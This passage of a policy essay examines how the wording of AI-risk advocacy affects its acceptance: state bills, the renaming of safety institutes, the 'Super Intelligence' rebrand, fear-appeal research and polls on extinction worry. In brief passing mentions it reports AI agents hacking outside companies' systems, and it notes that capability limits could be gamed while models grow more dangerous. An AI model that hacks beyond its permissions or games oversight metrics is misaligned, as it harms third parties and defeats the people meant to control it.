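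Isolating the effect of the wording would require a bill with SB 1047's duties and SB 53's vocabulary, or the reverse. Even that would only compare two kinds of official language, because neither bill defined its subject as extinction. The history is consistent with the view that the word "extinction" would have kept SB 53 from passing, but it doesn't test that view.

Illinois provides a partial test of how much a bill's content affects its acceptability. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is broadly similar to California's law but also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require such audits. The Illinois legislature thus accepted a duty that California had dropped a year earlier. This doesn't prove that vocabulary is unimportant,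 because the politics of AI had changed in that year and the states differ in many ways. But it shows that a sponsor who starts with weak duties and official language can hope for stronger duties later, which is the best practical argument for this approach.

### From "safety" to "security"

Official vocabulary changes with governments, and "safety" lost favor in 2025. Britain and the United States had each set up an AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to test advanced models. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told other governments that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Three days later, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

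The British government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It added a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, insisted that its work would not otherwise change.

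He seems to have been largely right. The institute continued to test models for dangerous abilities, and that July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Research relevant to extinction continued under the new name, but discrimination, which critics of extinction talk want governments to take more seriously, fell outside the institute's focus. Advocates who switch from "safety" to "security" should expect to draw more attention to some harms and less to others.

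The US institute lost the word "safety" from its name in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that the old standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre's new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. But it kept its agreements with developers and went on testing models for risks such as hacking and biological weapons.

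In both countries the new name came with new instructions from ministers, so we can't tell how much difference the name made by itself. A name like "security" may have helped the testing survive under governments that disliked "safety", or those governments may have wanted the testing anyway and changed the name to suit their politics.

The Trump administration's later documents make the first possibility more plausible. The White House opens its June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It then accepts that advanced AI raises new national security concerns that call for coordinated action. The administration had mocked "safety", but it was willing to act on some of the same dangers as matters of national security.

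### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

President Trump then renamed the technology itself. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea to July 2025, when Trump said he couldn't stand the word "artificial". In December he suggested "supreme intelligence". On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations that American documents would use the term "Super Intelligence" from then on, and added, "Let's see if I have any power."

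A week later he signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", and not to "acknowledge" the old terms. The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes.

The legal meaning stayed the same because the order borrows the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. An email filter that predicts which messages are spam therefore counts as Super Intelligence under the order, although it is far from superintelligence in the older sense.

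The definition may change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, and Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) puts the deadline at 28 November. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies, often for the same systems, until Congress acts.

The new name quickly became a sign of loyalty. Trump called people who kept saying "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", and Elon Musk said he would rename his company's AI unit SpaceXSI. When a reporter asked the secretary of homeland security in November whether AI had caused a nationwide halt to flights, he replied, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember."

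Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, promised that from the next year Congress would say "SI" only for a model at or near real superintelligence. Even federal agencies comply unevenly. Half of the 12 projects in one Department of Energy announcement about "Super Intelligence" had "AI" in their names.

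"Super Intelligence" may therefore signal which side the speaker is on, much as "death tax" does. A poll about rules for "Super Intelligence" could end up measuring opinions of Trump. Until now the parties' voters have mostly agreed about AI regulation, and a partisan name for the technology could make that agreement harder to keep.

### The Accord, and what happens to a ban on superintelligence

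On the day he signed the order, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

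"Accord" suggests an agreement between governments, and Trump reportedly called the superintelligence accord "morally binding". Kanchwala explains in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it created no legally binding rules. Someone who heard only the name could easily think the US government had regulated superintelligence.

The commitments still have some substance. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to give the framework legal force. If it does, federal policy will include audits under a name chosen to celebrate AI, without anyone having to warn of catastrophe.

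The new vocabulary is awkward for people who want to ban superintelligence. When Senator Sanders calls for a ban, he means systems that don't yet exist and that could escape human control. In the federal government's vocabulary, a ban on "Super Intelligence" would cover chatbots, spam filters and the software that reads medical scans. An opponent could use the official term correctly and say that Sanders wants to outlaw Super Intelligence, without having to invent a hostile name for the bill.

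The damage from the renaming should be limited in law, because a bill can define its own terms. The Sanders and Casar bill also uses the term "artificial superintelligence", and the adjective, which Trump dislikes, helps to distinguish the two meanings. The danger is greater in headlines and polls, which rarely include definitions. Pollsters can avoid the problem by describing the systems, as the AI Policy Institute did in June when it asked about a ban on AI "more powerful" than today's. The renaming would not change the meaning of that question.

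The name could also backfire on the administration. Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) observes that the word evokes doom for people who share Yudkowsky and Soares's fears. A voter who has read their book may not be reassured to hear that the government is promoting "Super Intelligence" in schools. The AI industry still uses the word in its older sense. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people.

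Litt (2026), in *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, worries instead that the way people talk about AI already emphasizes intelligence too much and artifice too little. The word "artificial" at least reminds listeners that somebody made the system, and Gebru and Bender would add that its makers should be accountable for it.

Trump probably caused the confusion by accident, because he wanted a grander word and picked one that his critics were already using. He had complained about "artificial" more than a year earlier, and just before his speech he was still asking his followers to choose among "superior", "extreme" and "supreme". The timing is also consistent with a deliberate choice, since the order came weeks after the warnings from inside Anthropic. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico's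 description of the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

### "Doomer", "limits" and "pacing"

Opponents of AI regulation often call people who warn about extinction "doomers." The word implies that these people expect catastrophe because of their temperament more than the evidence. It groups a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% with an author who is nearly certain of it. It also lets a speaker dismiss a proposal by describing its supporters, without discussing what the proposal would do.

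David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's AI adviser, declared in August 2025 that "doomer narratives" had been wrong. That October he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to capture its regulators and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation. Anthropic had just helped to pass SB 53, which is worded in terms of 50 casualties and published frameworks. Sacks was replying to an essay in which one of the company's founders admitted to being afraid of AI, so he may not have been reacting to the law's wording. But the episode suggests that official language in a bill won't protect its supporters from such labels if they speak more bluntly elsewhere.

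By late 2026 AI companies were looking for terms between "pause" and "race". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, published by The Next Web that November, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

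Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by its co-founder Jared Kaplan. "Pacing" sounds moderate because a runner who paces herself still intends to finish. A "limit" sounds firmer, but OpenAI's limits would move as safeguards improved. With either word, a company can acknowledge the danger without accepting a ban, which may also appeal to legislators who think a ban goes too far. Either word could equally describe a real restraint or a schedule the companies would have followed anyway.

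The difference depends on what the companies measure, as in a statute. OpenAI suggested measuring perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit based on it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and can make it more capable without improving its perplexity. A company could then truthfully say it was within its limit while its models became more dangerous.

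## Whether alarming language motivates or repels

Many advocates prefer official language partly because they expect talk of extinction to make people stop listening. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that engaging the public directly on existential risk is the best strategy, "or even a viable one". Soares thinks people respond better to a plain account of the danger. Psychologists have tested fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly to learn how to get people to look after their health. A fear appeal is a message that stresses a threat to change attitudes or behaviour.

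### Threat first, then efficacy

The extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, is one of the most widely used theories of fear appeals. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat, Fear, Anger* explains that, in this model, a listener makes two judgements in turn. She first judges how bad the threat would be and whether it could happen to her. If it seems minor or remote, she ignores the message.

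If the threat worries her, she judges efficacy, which also has two parts: whether the recommended response works and whether she can carry it out. If she thinks both are true, she tries to control the danger by following the advice. If she doesn't, she tries to control her fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject, deciding that the speaker is exaggerating, or resenting the attempt to scare her. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of warnings about alcohol, calls these two paths danger control and fear control. On this theory, a message that combines high threat with low efficacy may lead to avoidance.

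The model suits smoking well, because a smoker who learns that cigarettes cause cancer can quit. A voter who fears AI has to rely on other people. She can support a law, but enough others must support it too, legislators must pass it, and it must work. She may lose heart at any of these steps.

Making the threat sound bigger can also make the remedy look weaker. If the senator says that a future AI could outwit all of humanity and then proposes her shutdown bill, a thoughtful listener may wonder why such a system would let anybody reach the off switch. MIRI's treaty seems better matched to the danger, but a voter might doubt that the United States and China would ever sign it.

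The wording of a warning can help a little by suggesting something people could do. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* implies that people could choose not to build it, while "AI could kill us all" doesn't suggest any action.

### What 248 samples show

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles on fear appeals, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none. The researchers averaged the effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, measured in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that people moved in the direction the message recommended.

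| Type of fear appeal | Samples | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 248 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without one | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| About health | 202 | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
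| About the environment or society | 13 | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 |

An effect of 0.29 is fairly small. It would put the average person who saw the more frightening message above about 61% of the comparison group. But it is positive, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. Messages without a statement about efficacy still worked, but less well. The evidence therefore supports a mild version of Witte's theory, in which efficacy makes a warning more effective, and counts against the strong version, in which a warning without it backfires.

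Even the mild version rests on comparisons between studies that differed in other ways, and the results of individual studies conflict. Wong and Cappella found an effect of 0.81 with an efficacy message and no effect without one. Wurtele and Maddux found very large effects both with no efficacy message (1.42) and with a full one (1.22), though with only 40 people in each comparison.

A more frightening message isn't always more effective. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison between highly and moderately frightening messages, the difference in effect was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. An advocate might therefore gain nothing by warning of a disaster that kills everyone instead of one that kills thousands, though the interval is wide enough that she might also gain or lose a fair amount.

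These results include little evidence about support for policy. Most of the studies asked people to do something for their own benefit, such as get vaccinated or drive more safely. Only 13 samples concerned the environment or society, and a message about the environment may ask people to recycle rather than back a law. Fear appeals might work better in politics in one respect, since telling a pollster that you support a bill is much easier than giving up cigarettes. The table also suggests that fear may be more effective for getting a signature than for keeping volunteers coming back every week.

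Psychologists still argue about whether fear appeals change what people do. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while critics think they provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. But only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

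### Whether people shut out talk of death

Extinction might be a special case because it involves death. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on terror management theory, which distinguishes two kinds of defence against reminders of death. People first push the thought away, for instance by finding fault with the warning. Later, once they have stopped consciously thinking about death, they cling to whatever gives their lives meaning.

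In a typical experiment, some participants imagine their own death and others imagine something merely unpleasant, such as dental pain. The researchers then measure how strongly each group defends its country or values. Hundreds of published studies have reported that thinking about death makes people defend them more strongly.

Large replications have found little evidence of the mortality salience effect. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) repeated a well-known 1994 experiment in 21 laboratories with over 2,000 participants. They found a difference of 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, and involving the original researchers did not increase it. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two further experiments, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, that also failed to find the effect.

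The theory's claim that imagining your own death brings thoughts of death to mind has held up better. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, confirmed it in an experiment with 3,447 people across 22 laboratories. These thoughts came to mind most easily right afterward, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people quickly suppress them.

If journals mostly print positive results, hundreds of successful studies may be weaker evidence than they seem. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in the literature on terror management theory, which it put at between 643 and 825 studies. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a sceptical analysis of the same data, suggests that the review may be "the nail in the coffin" for the theory. Members of the review team had been less harsh in 2019,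 when *Using P-Curve to Find Evidential Value in the Terror Management Literature* (Benjamin, Chen and colleagues) concluded that the effect was real but much smaller than psychologists had believed. One psychologist who has argued with the theory's supporters for over three decades says his own laboratory has reproduced the effect more than a dozen times.

A small effect may therefore exist, but it is a poor basis for a communication strategy. Even a large effect wouldn't show that people ignore warnings about extinction. Someone who holds more tightly to her values when she thinks about death might care about her children's future, and so support the senator's bill more strongly.

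The meta-analysis offers a more direct test, because 89 of its 248 samples saw a message that mentioned death. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from terror management theory and found support for none of them. But when researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues treat these effects as equal because their confidence intervals overlap slightly, but the gap is about 2.4 times its standard error, which makes chance an unlikely explanation despite the overlap.

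So mentioning death may weaken a warning at first. But the studies also differed in their subjects and audiences. The researchers' regressions gave the same results as their comparison of intervals. The messages that mentioned death still moved people in the intended direction, which we wouldn't expect if people had simply stopped listening.

### Doom and the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI than smoking is, because individuals can't solve it alone and the remedies are political. Researchers have tested different terms for it, such as "global warming" and "climate change", and how frightening a message should be.

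*Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) gave the best-known argument against dire messages. Many people believe the world is basically just and orderly. A forecast that catastrophe will harm innocent people threatens this belief, and people can protect the belief by deciding that global warming isn't real.

In their first experiment, 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, read a news article on global warming that ended either with apocalyptic consequences or with possible solutions, such as technology to reduce emissions. According to the Association for Psychological Science, those who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming and had more faith in science.

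The second experiment tried to vary belief in a just world. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that 45 people recruited online unscrambled sentences. Half of the people got sentences stating that justice always prevails, and the others got sentences stating that it often doesn't. Feinberg and Willer found support for their explanation in both experiments.

Groups of about 48 and 22 people are too small to settle the question. The first experiment also compared dire consequences with solutions, so the article about solutions may have done better because it made the problem seem manageable (an efficacy effect). If so, a message could get the same benefit by describing both the catastrophe and the solution.

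Later, larger experiments pointed the other way. In two of them, with 200 and 449 Americans, people who read a climate message with a pessimistic ending rated the risk about 0.4 points higher on an eight-point scale than people who read one with an optimistic ending, though the first result fell just short of statistical significance. A third experiment, with 1,115 Americans, added a fatalistic ending suggesting it was too late to turn things around. Readers of all three endings were about equally likely to believe that their own actions affected climate change. If messages of doom make people feel helpless, the fatalistic ending should have weakened that belief.

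### One message, different effects in 63 countries

The largest test of a doom message suggests that alarming language may motivate people on some outcomes and repel them on others. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a passage of literature. One intervention used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change to produce negative emotions. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for policies such as carbon taxes, willingness to share a fact about climate change on social media, and how much work participants did on a task that paid for planting real trees.

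The doom message raised willingness to share by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other intervention, and it worked even on people who mostly didn't believe in climate change. It did less for policy support. The most effective intervention for policy support was writing a letter for a child to read in the future, which raised it by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale.

The doom message reduced support for policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65 out of 100. This is the best evidence that alarming language can put people off a policy. However, the researchers had to estimate initial beliefs statistically, and the result concerns a minority of participants, since average belief was 85.7. A similar effect could be more damaging for AI policy, because most voters don't think extinction is likely. But opinions about AI may be less settled than those of people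 who doubt climate change, many of whom have heard the arguments for years and taken a side.

The doom message also reduced tree planting. Participants searched screens of numbers for certain combinations, and each page they completed, up to eight, paid for a tree. Frightened people may have felt that a few trees were pointless against so large a problem, which would fit Witte's model.

Participants may instead have run out of patience, because the interventions that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues allowed for time, five interventions appeared to increase planting, but the doom message wasn't one of them. Another intervention that reduced planting presented climate change as close and personal. In a later study, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, the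 same approach made people more willing to exert effort. The procedure therefore seems more likely to have caused the original drop, at least for that intervention. The later study also tested alarming information, but its title lists only two other approaches as increasing motivation.

Cheung-Blunden and Zhou (2025), in *When Fear Backfires*, found a similar gap between sharing and effort. They showed 593 Canadians ten tweets, either about everyday life or about illegal border crossings and terrorism, and asked them to summarise what they had read. More fearful people wanted to share more tweets, but when the subject was threatening they wrote shorter summaries and finished sooner. The threatening tweets didn't make people any more afraid than the everyday ones, so the study compares people who were already more or less fearful and can't show that fear caused the difference.

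Readers' willingness to share a warning is still useful to a campaign that wants attention. But wide sharing does not mean that readers will phone a senator, or that those who doubted the danger now support her bill.

### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

Johanna Roniger directly tested emotional appeals about AI catastrophe in a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that powerful AI could cause catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. One article focused on the risks, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read no article.

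The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale of existential risk from AI, 9% of people who read the fearful article chose the highest answer, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest answer. If frightening people about extinction made them dismiss the danger, we would expect more of them to choose the lowest answer.

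Roniger also asked about two policies. The first was regulation by a federal agency, similar to how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support for it compared with the control group. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for the second policy, a six-month pause on some AI development.

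Her analysis of why this happened fits Witte's model fairly well. People were more likely to support regulation if they felt more fear, thought regulation would work, or found the article credible. The hopeful article did better on the last two, which seems to have made up for its being less frightening. Support for the pause was higher among people who felt afraid and lower among those who felt hopeful. This makes sense, since someone who has just read that researchers are making progress on safety has less reason to want them to stop.

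Both the fearful and the hopeful articles made people slightly more inclined to read about AI risk and to start a conversation about it. Roniger measured only what people intended to do.

She acknowledges that this was her first study of this kind, that she had one summer to write it, and that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, so some of the results may be due to chance. She used only one article for each tone, and any of them may have done well or badly for reasons unrelated to emotion. Her explanations also depend on feelings and judgements that she measured but didn't assign at random, so people who already wanted regulation may have found the articles more credible for that reason.

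Nor does the lack of a significant difference on regulation mean that the three articles worked equally well. With about 300 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/300) ≈ 0.23

standard deviations. It could easily miss a smaller difference, and 0.23 is nearly as large as the average effect of a fear appeal in the meta-analysis.

### A frightening article in a larger sample

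Three researchers at Georgia State University published a larger experiment in the journal Science Communication in 2025. In May 2024 they gave Americans either a brief definition of AI or the definition followed by a mock news article of just over 400 words. One article promised better health care, education and public safety. The other covered the same subjects negatively, warning for example that students might stop learning to write, and also described the harm that unfeeling robots might do. The analysis covered 1,330 people who read only the definition, 829 who read the positive article and 877 who read the negative one.

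The negative article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The positive article raised support for development by 0.24 but had no detectable effect on support for regulation. Bad news therefore had more influence than good news, and it affected support for development more than support for regulation. Support for regulation may already have been too high to rise much.

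The negative article also made people more likely to agree that scientists should understand the problems AI might cause before releasing more of it (up 0.31 points). But it reduced by 0.22 points their confidence that science can overcome problems without creating new ones. An advocate who warns about AI to raise money for safety research might therefore weaken people's faith that the research will work.

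The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so the people who remained in the other groups may have been more patient or more interested in AI from the start. This flaw could have affected all these numbers. The negative article also combined many harms, so we can't tell which changed people's minds, and it wasn't mainly about extinction.

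An earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021) mentioned extinction only in passing. Some participants read one sentence saying that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% in this group, 59% among people who read a positive sentence, and 58% among those who read neither. The researchers also showed some people pictures of menacing film robots, which made no difference on their own. A single alarming sentence apparently has much less effect than a whole article, perhaps because it gives people no reason to believe the claim.

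### What fear changes, and what it needs

Fear most reliably changes how large people think the danger is. Roniger's fearful article had this effect, and so did the headlines about existential risk that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Fear also seems to increase support for slowing AI down. A hopeful account may build support for ordinary regulation about as well, as long as people believe the account and think the regulation would help. Nobody has yet shown that fear of AI leads people to take much action that requires effort or sacrifice.

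People generally do not seem to be put off by talk of extinction. The climate results suggest that it may still put off those who already doubt the danger, who are also the people an advocate most needs to persuade.

These findings don't contradict the MaxDiff test in which messages about existential risk ranked last, because most fear-appeal experiments compare a frightening message with a milder one or none, not with a message about jobs. The ranking should matter to a campaign that can afford only one advertisement. But a senator who is asked by a reporter whether AI could kill everyone is choosing between answering frankly and changing the subject.

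If the senator answers frankly, efficacy and credibility should guide the rest of what she says. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories in which harm is inevitable. The fatalistic climate message did less damage than this advice implies, but following the advice has little downside. She could explain how engineers would test the off switch and what would happen to a company that failed the test. She could also mention that 86% of voters in the June survey wanted such a switch, which might persuade a listener that the bill could pass. For credibility, she could point to the AI system that hacked outsiders.

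Researchers could test whether Witte's theory applies to AI policy by varying the threat and the remedy separately. Half the participants would read that AI might cause extinction, and half that it might cause a deadly hospital failure. Some in each group would also read evidence that a shutdown law would work. If the theory applies, that evidence should raise support for the law more among those who read about extinction.

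## Whether belief in extinction risk becomes support for strong policy

Making people take extinction more seriously helps a campaigner only if it also changes what those people want governments to do. In 2026 large majorities of Americans told pollsters they worried about AI and human survival, but far fewer wanted to stop AI development. Many people who aren't worried about extinction still want AI regulated.

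### Four ways to ask about human survival

In June 2026, Jain reported The Argument's finding that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. Less than four months later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll for Politico in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Earlier, in the spring, 45% had told the polling firm YouGov (2026) that they were concerned about the end of the human race.

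| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April | 1,099 adult citizens | How concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
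| Public First, for Politico | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | How large the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | US adults | How concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Only the YouGov row quotes the question itself. The others follow the published descriptions.

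One person could count as worried in some of these results and not in others without contradicting herself. Suppose a voter puts the chance of extinction at 10%. She wouldn't call it likely, because "likely" usually means more than 50%. She could reasonably call it a moderate or even significant risk, since a one-in-ten chance of everybody dying is far worse than most risks people worry about. She could certainly say she was concerned.

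"Concerned" is the hardest of these words to interpret. A commenter in the forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out that YouGov's question could be asking either how concerned people are given how likely they think the outcome is, or how bad they think the outcome would be. Someone who reads it the second way might answer "very concerned" while thinking extinction almost impossible.

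Quinnipiac also asked about a weaker claim than YouGov did. Future AI could "potentially threaten" human survival even if people would probably overcome the threat, whereas YouGov asked about the end of the human race. That difference may explain some of the gap between 73% and 45%.

In the Politico poll, 17% thought the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Without the last group, the total falls from 63% to 37%. Some journalists described the result in stronger words than the question used. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented a judgement about risk as fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) presented it as terror, though a person can think the risk is moderate without being terrified.

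Reading the four results as a trend would be a mistake. It would mean that public worry dropped from 45% to 27% in two months and then rose to 73% by the end of September. Nothing happened in April or May that would explain such a drop, but the change in wording from "concerned" to "likely" easily could.

The same mistake is possible with questions that look much more alike. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in May that 71% of respondents to a YouGov poll for The Economist thought AI was moving too fast. In October the figure was 64% in an AP-NORC poll, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The two organisations recruit their respondents differently and may have offered different answers, so the lower figure does not show that a month of warnings about extinction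 made Americans less concerned.

### Stopping, slowing and setting standards

Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had also reported, on 18 September, that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

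In Quinnipiac's results, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival and 30% wanted to stop. Even if everyone who wanted to stop was also concerned, that leaves 43% of adults, or about six in ten of those concerned, who were concerned but did not choose to stop. That figure is therefore a minimum. Since 38% were very concerned, the same reasoning shows that at least 8% of adults were very concerned but preferred something milder than a stop.

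Politico's poll seems to show more support for stopping, but its question apparently had no option to slow down. In the poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Some people who would choose "slow" from a list of four options will choose "pause" when the alternative is to carry on. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey similarly chose a ban over no regulation, but standards over a ban. A person could also want a pause because she thinks today's AI is good enough, without fearing extinction.

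"Slow" may also cover very different policies. Common Dreams quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, who wants to "pump the brakes" until there are rules, including mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. A company could meet that demand by testing its models more thoroughly and releasing them a few months later. But a voter who says "slow" may instead want a limit on how capable models can become, so a legislator can't tell from the 47% which policy she has a mandate for.

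Safety standards had more support than either slowing or stopping. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 13% of adults supported the standards without having that concern.

In YouGov's spring survey, three quarters of people wanted AI to be more regulated, including 48% who wanted it much more regulated. Only 45% were concerned about the end of the human race, so at least 30% of adults wanted more regulation without sharing that concern. Advocates of the senator's shutdown bill can appeal to these people without first convincing them that AI might kill everyone. It is harder to win support for a treaty against superintelligence, because most people who are already concerned don't seem to want development to stop.

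People who worry about extinction may be picturing different dangers. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents. So at least 40% of adults were concerned about human survival but did not choose autonomous agents as the greater worry. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a weapon can sensibly ask for security checks on users, but has less reason to support a ban on superintelligence than someone who fears losing control of it.

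### Agreement with the 2023 statement

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities cautioned that the 59% of Americans who agreed with the statement on extinction might not support specific policies. It added that others might support such policies without agreeing that AI was as serious a concern as pandemics or nuclear war.

The survey also found that an estimated 68% of adults worried about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all. Many people must therefore have agreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority while hardly worrying about AI themselves. These views are compatible. Most people would also call preventing nuclear war a global priority, though few think about it day to day.

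Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety), sorts the comments of the 31% who disagreed. Of these, 36% thought other problems mattered more, and climate change came up especially often. Another 23.4% said AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 21.6% said it wasn't a threat yet. Smaller groups expected humans to stay in control or pointed to AI's benefits (8.8% each). Only 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction, a reaction advocates often worry about.

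Many in the first group objected to the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. The comparison may have made AI sound like a problem for governments, but it also gave some readers a reason to disagree. Rethink Priorities cautions that the comments don't prove a backlash. These people might have been just as unconcerned about AI if the statement hadn't mentioned nuclear war.

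Other commenters rejected the claim of extinction risk but still wanted something done. One didn't believe that AI posed an extinction risk but thought people should use and monitor it carefully. Another considered governments that turn AI on their own citizens a much greater danger. A pollster would count both as opponents of the statement, yet either might well support mandatory testing or limits on surveillance.

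These surveys are now more than three years old, and AI has changed a lot since. One respondent argued that AI was nowhere near dangerous because Siri couldn't reliably transcribe text messages. Few people would use that example today, after news reports of AI agents hacking into other companies' systems. The 21.6% who said "not yet" may now be easier to persuade.

### Belief without priority

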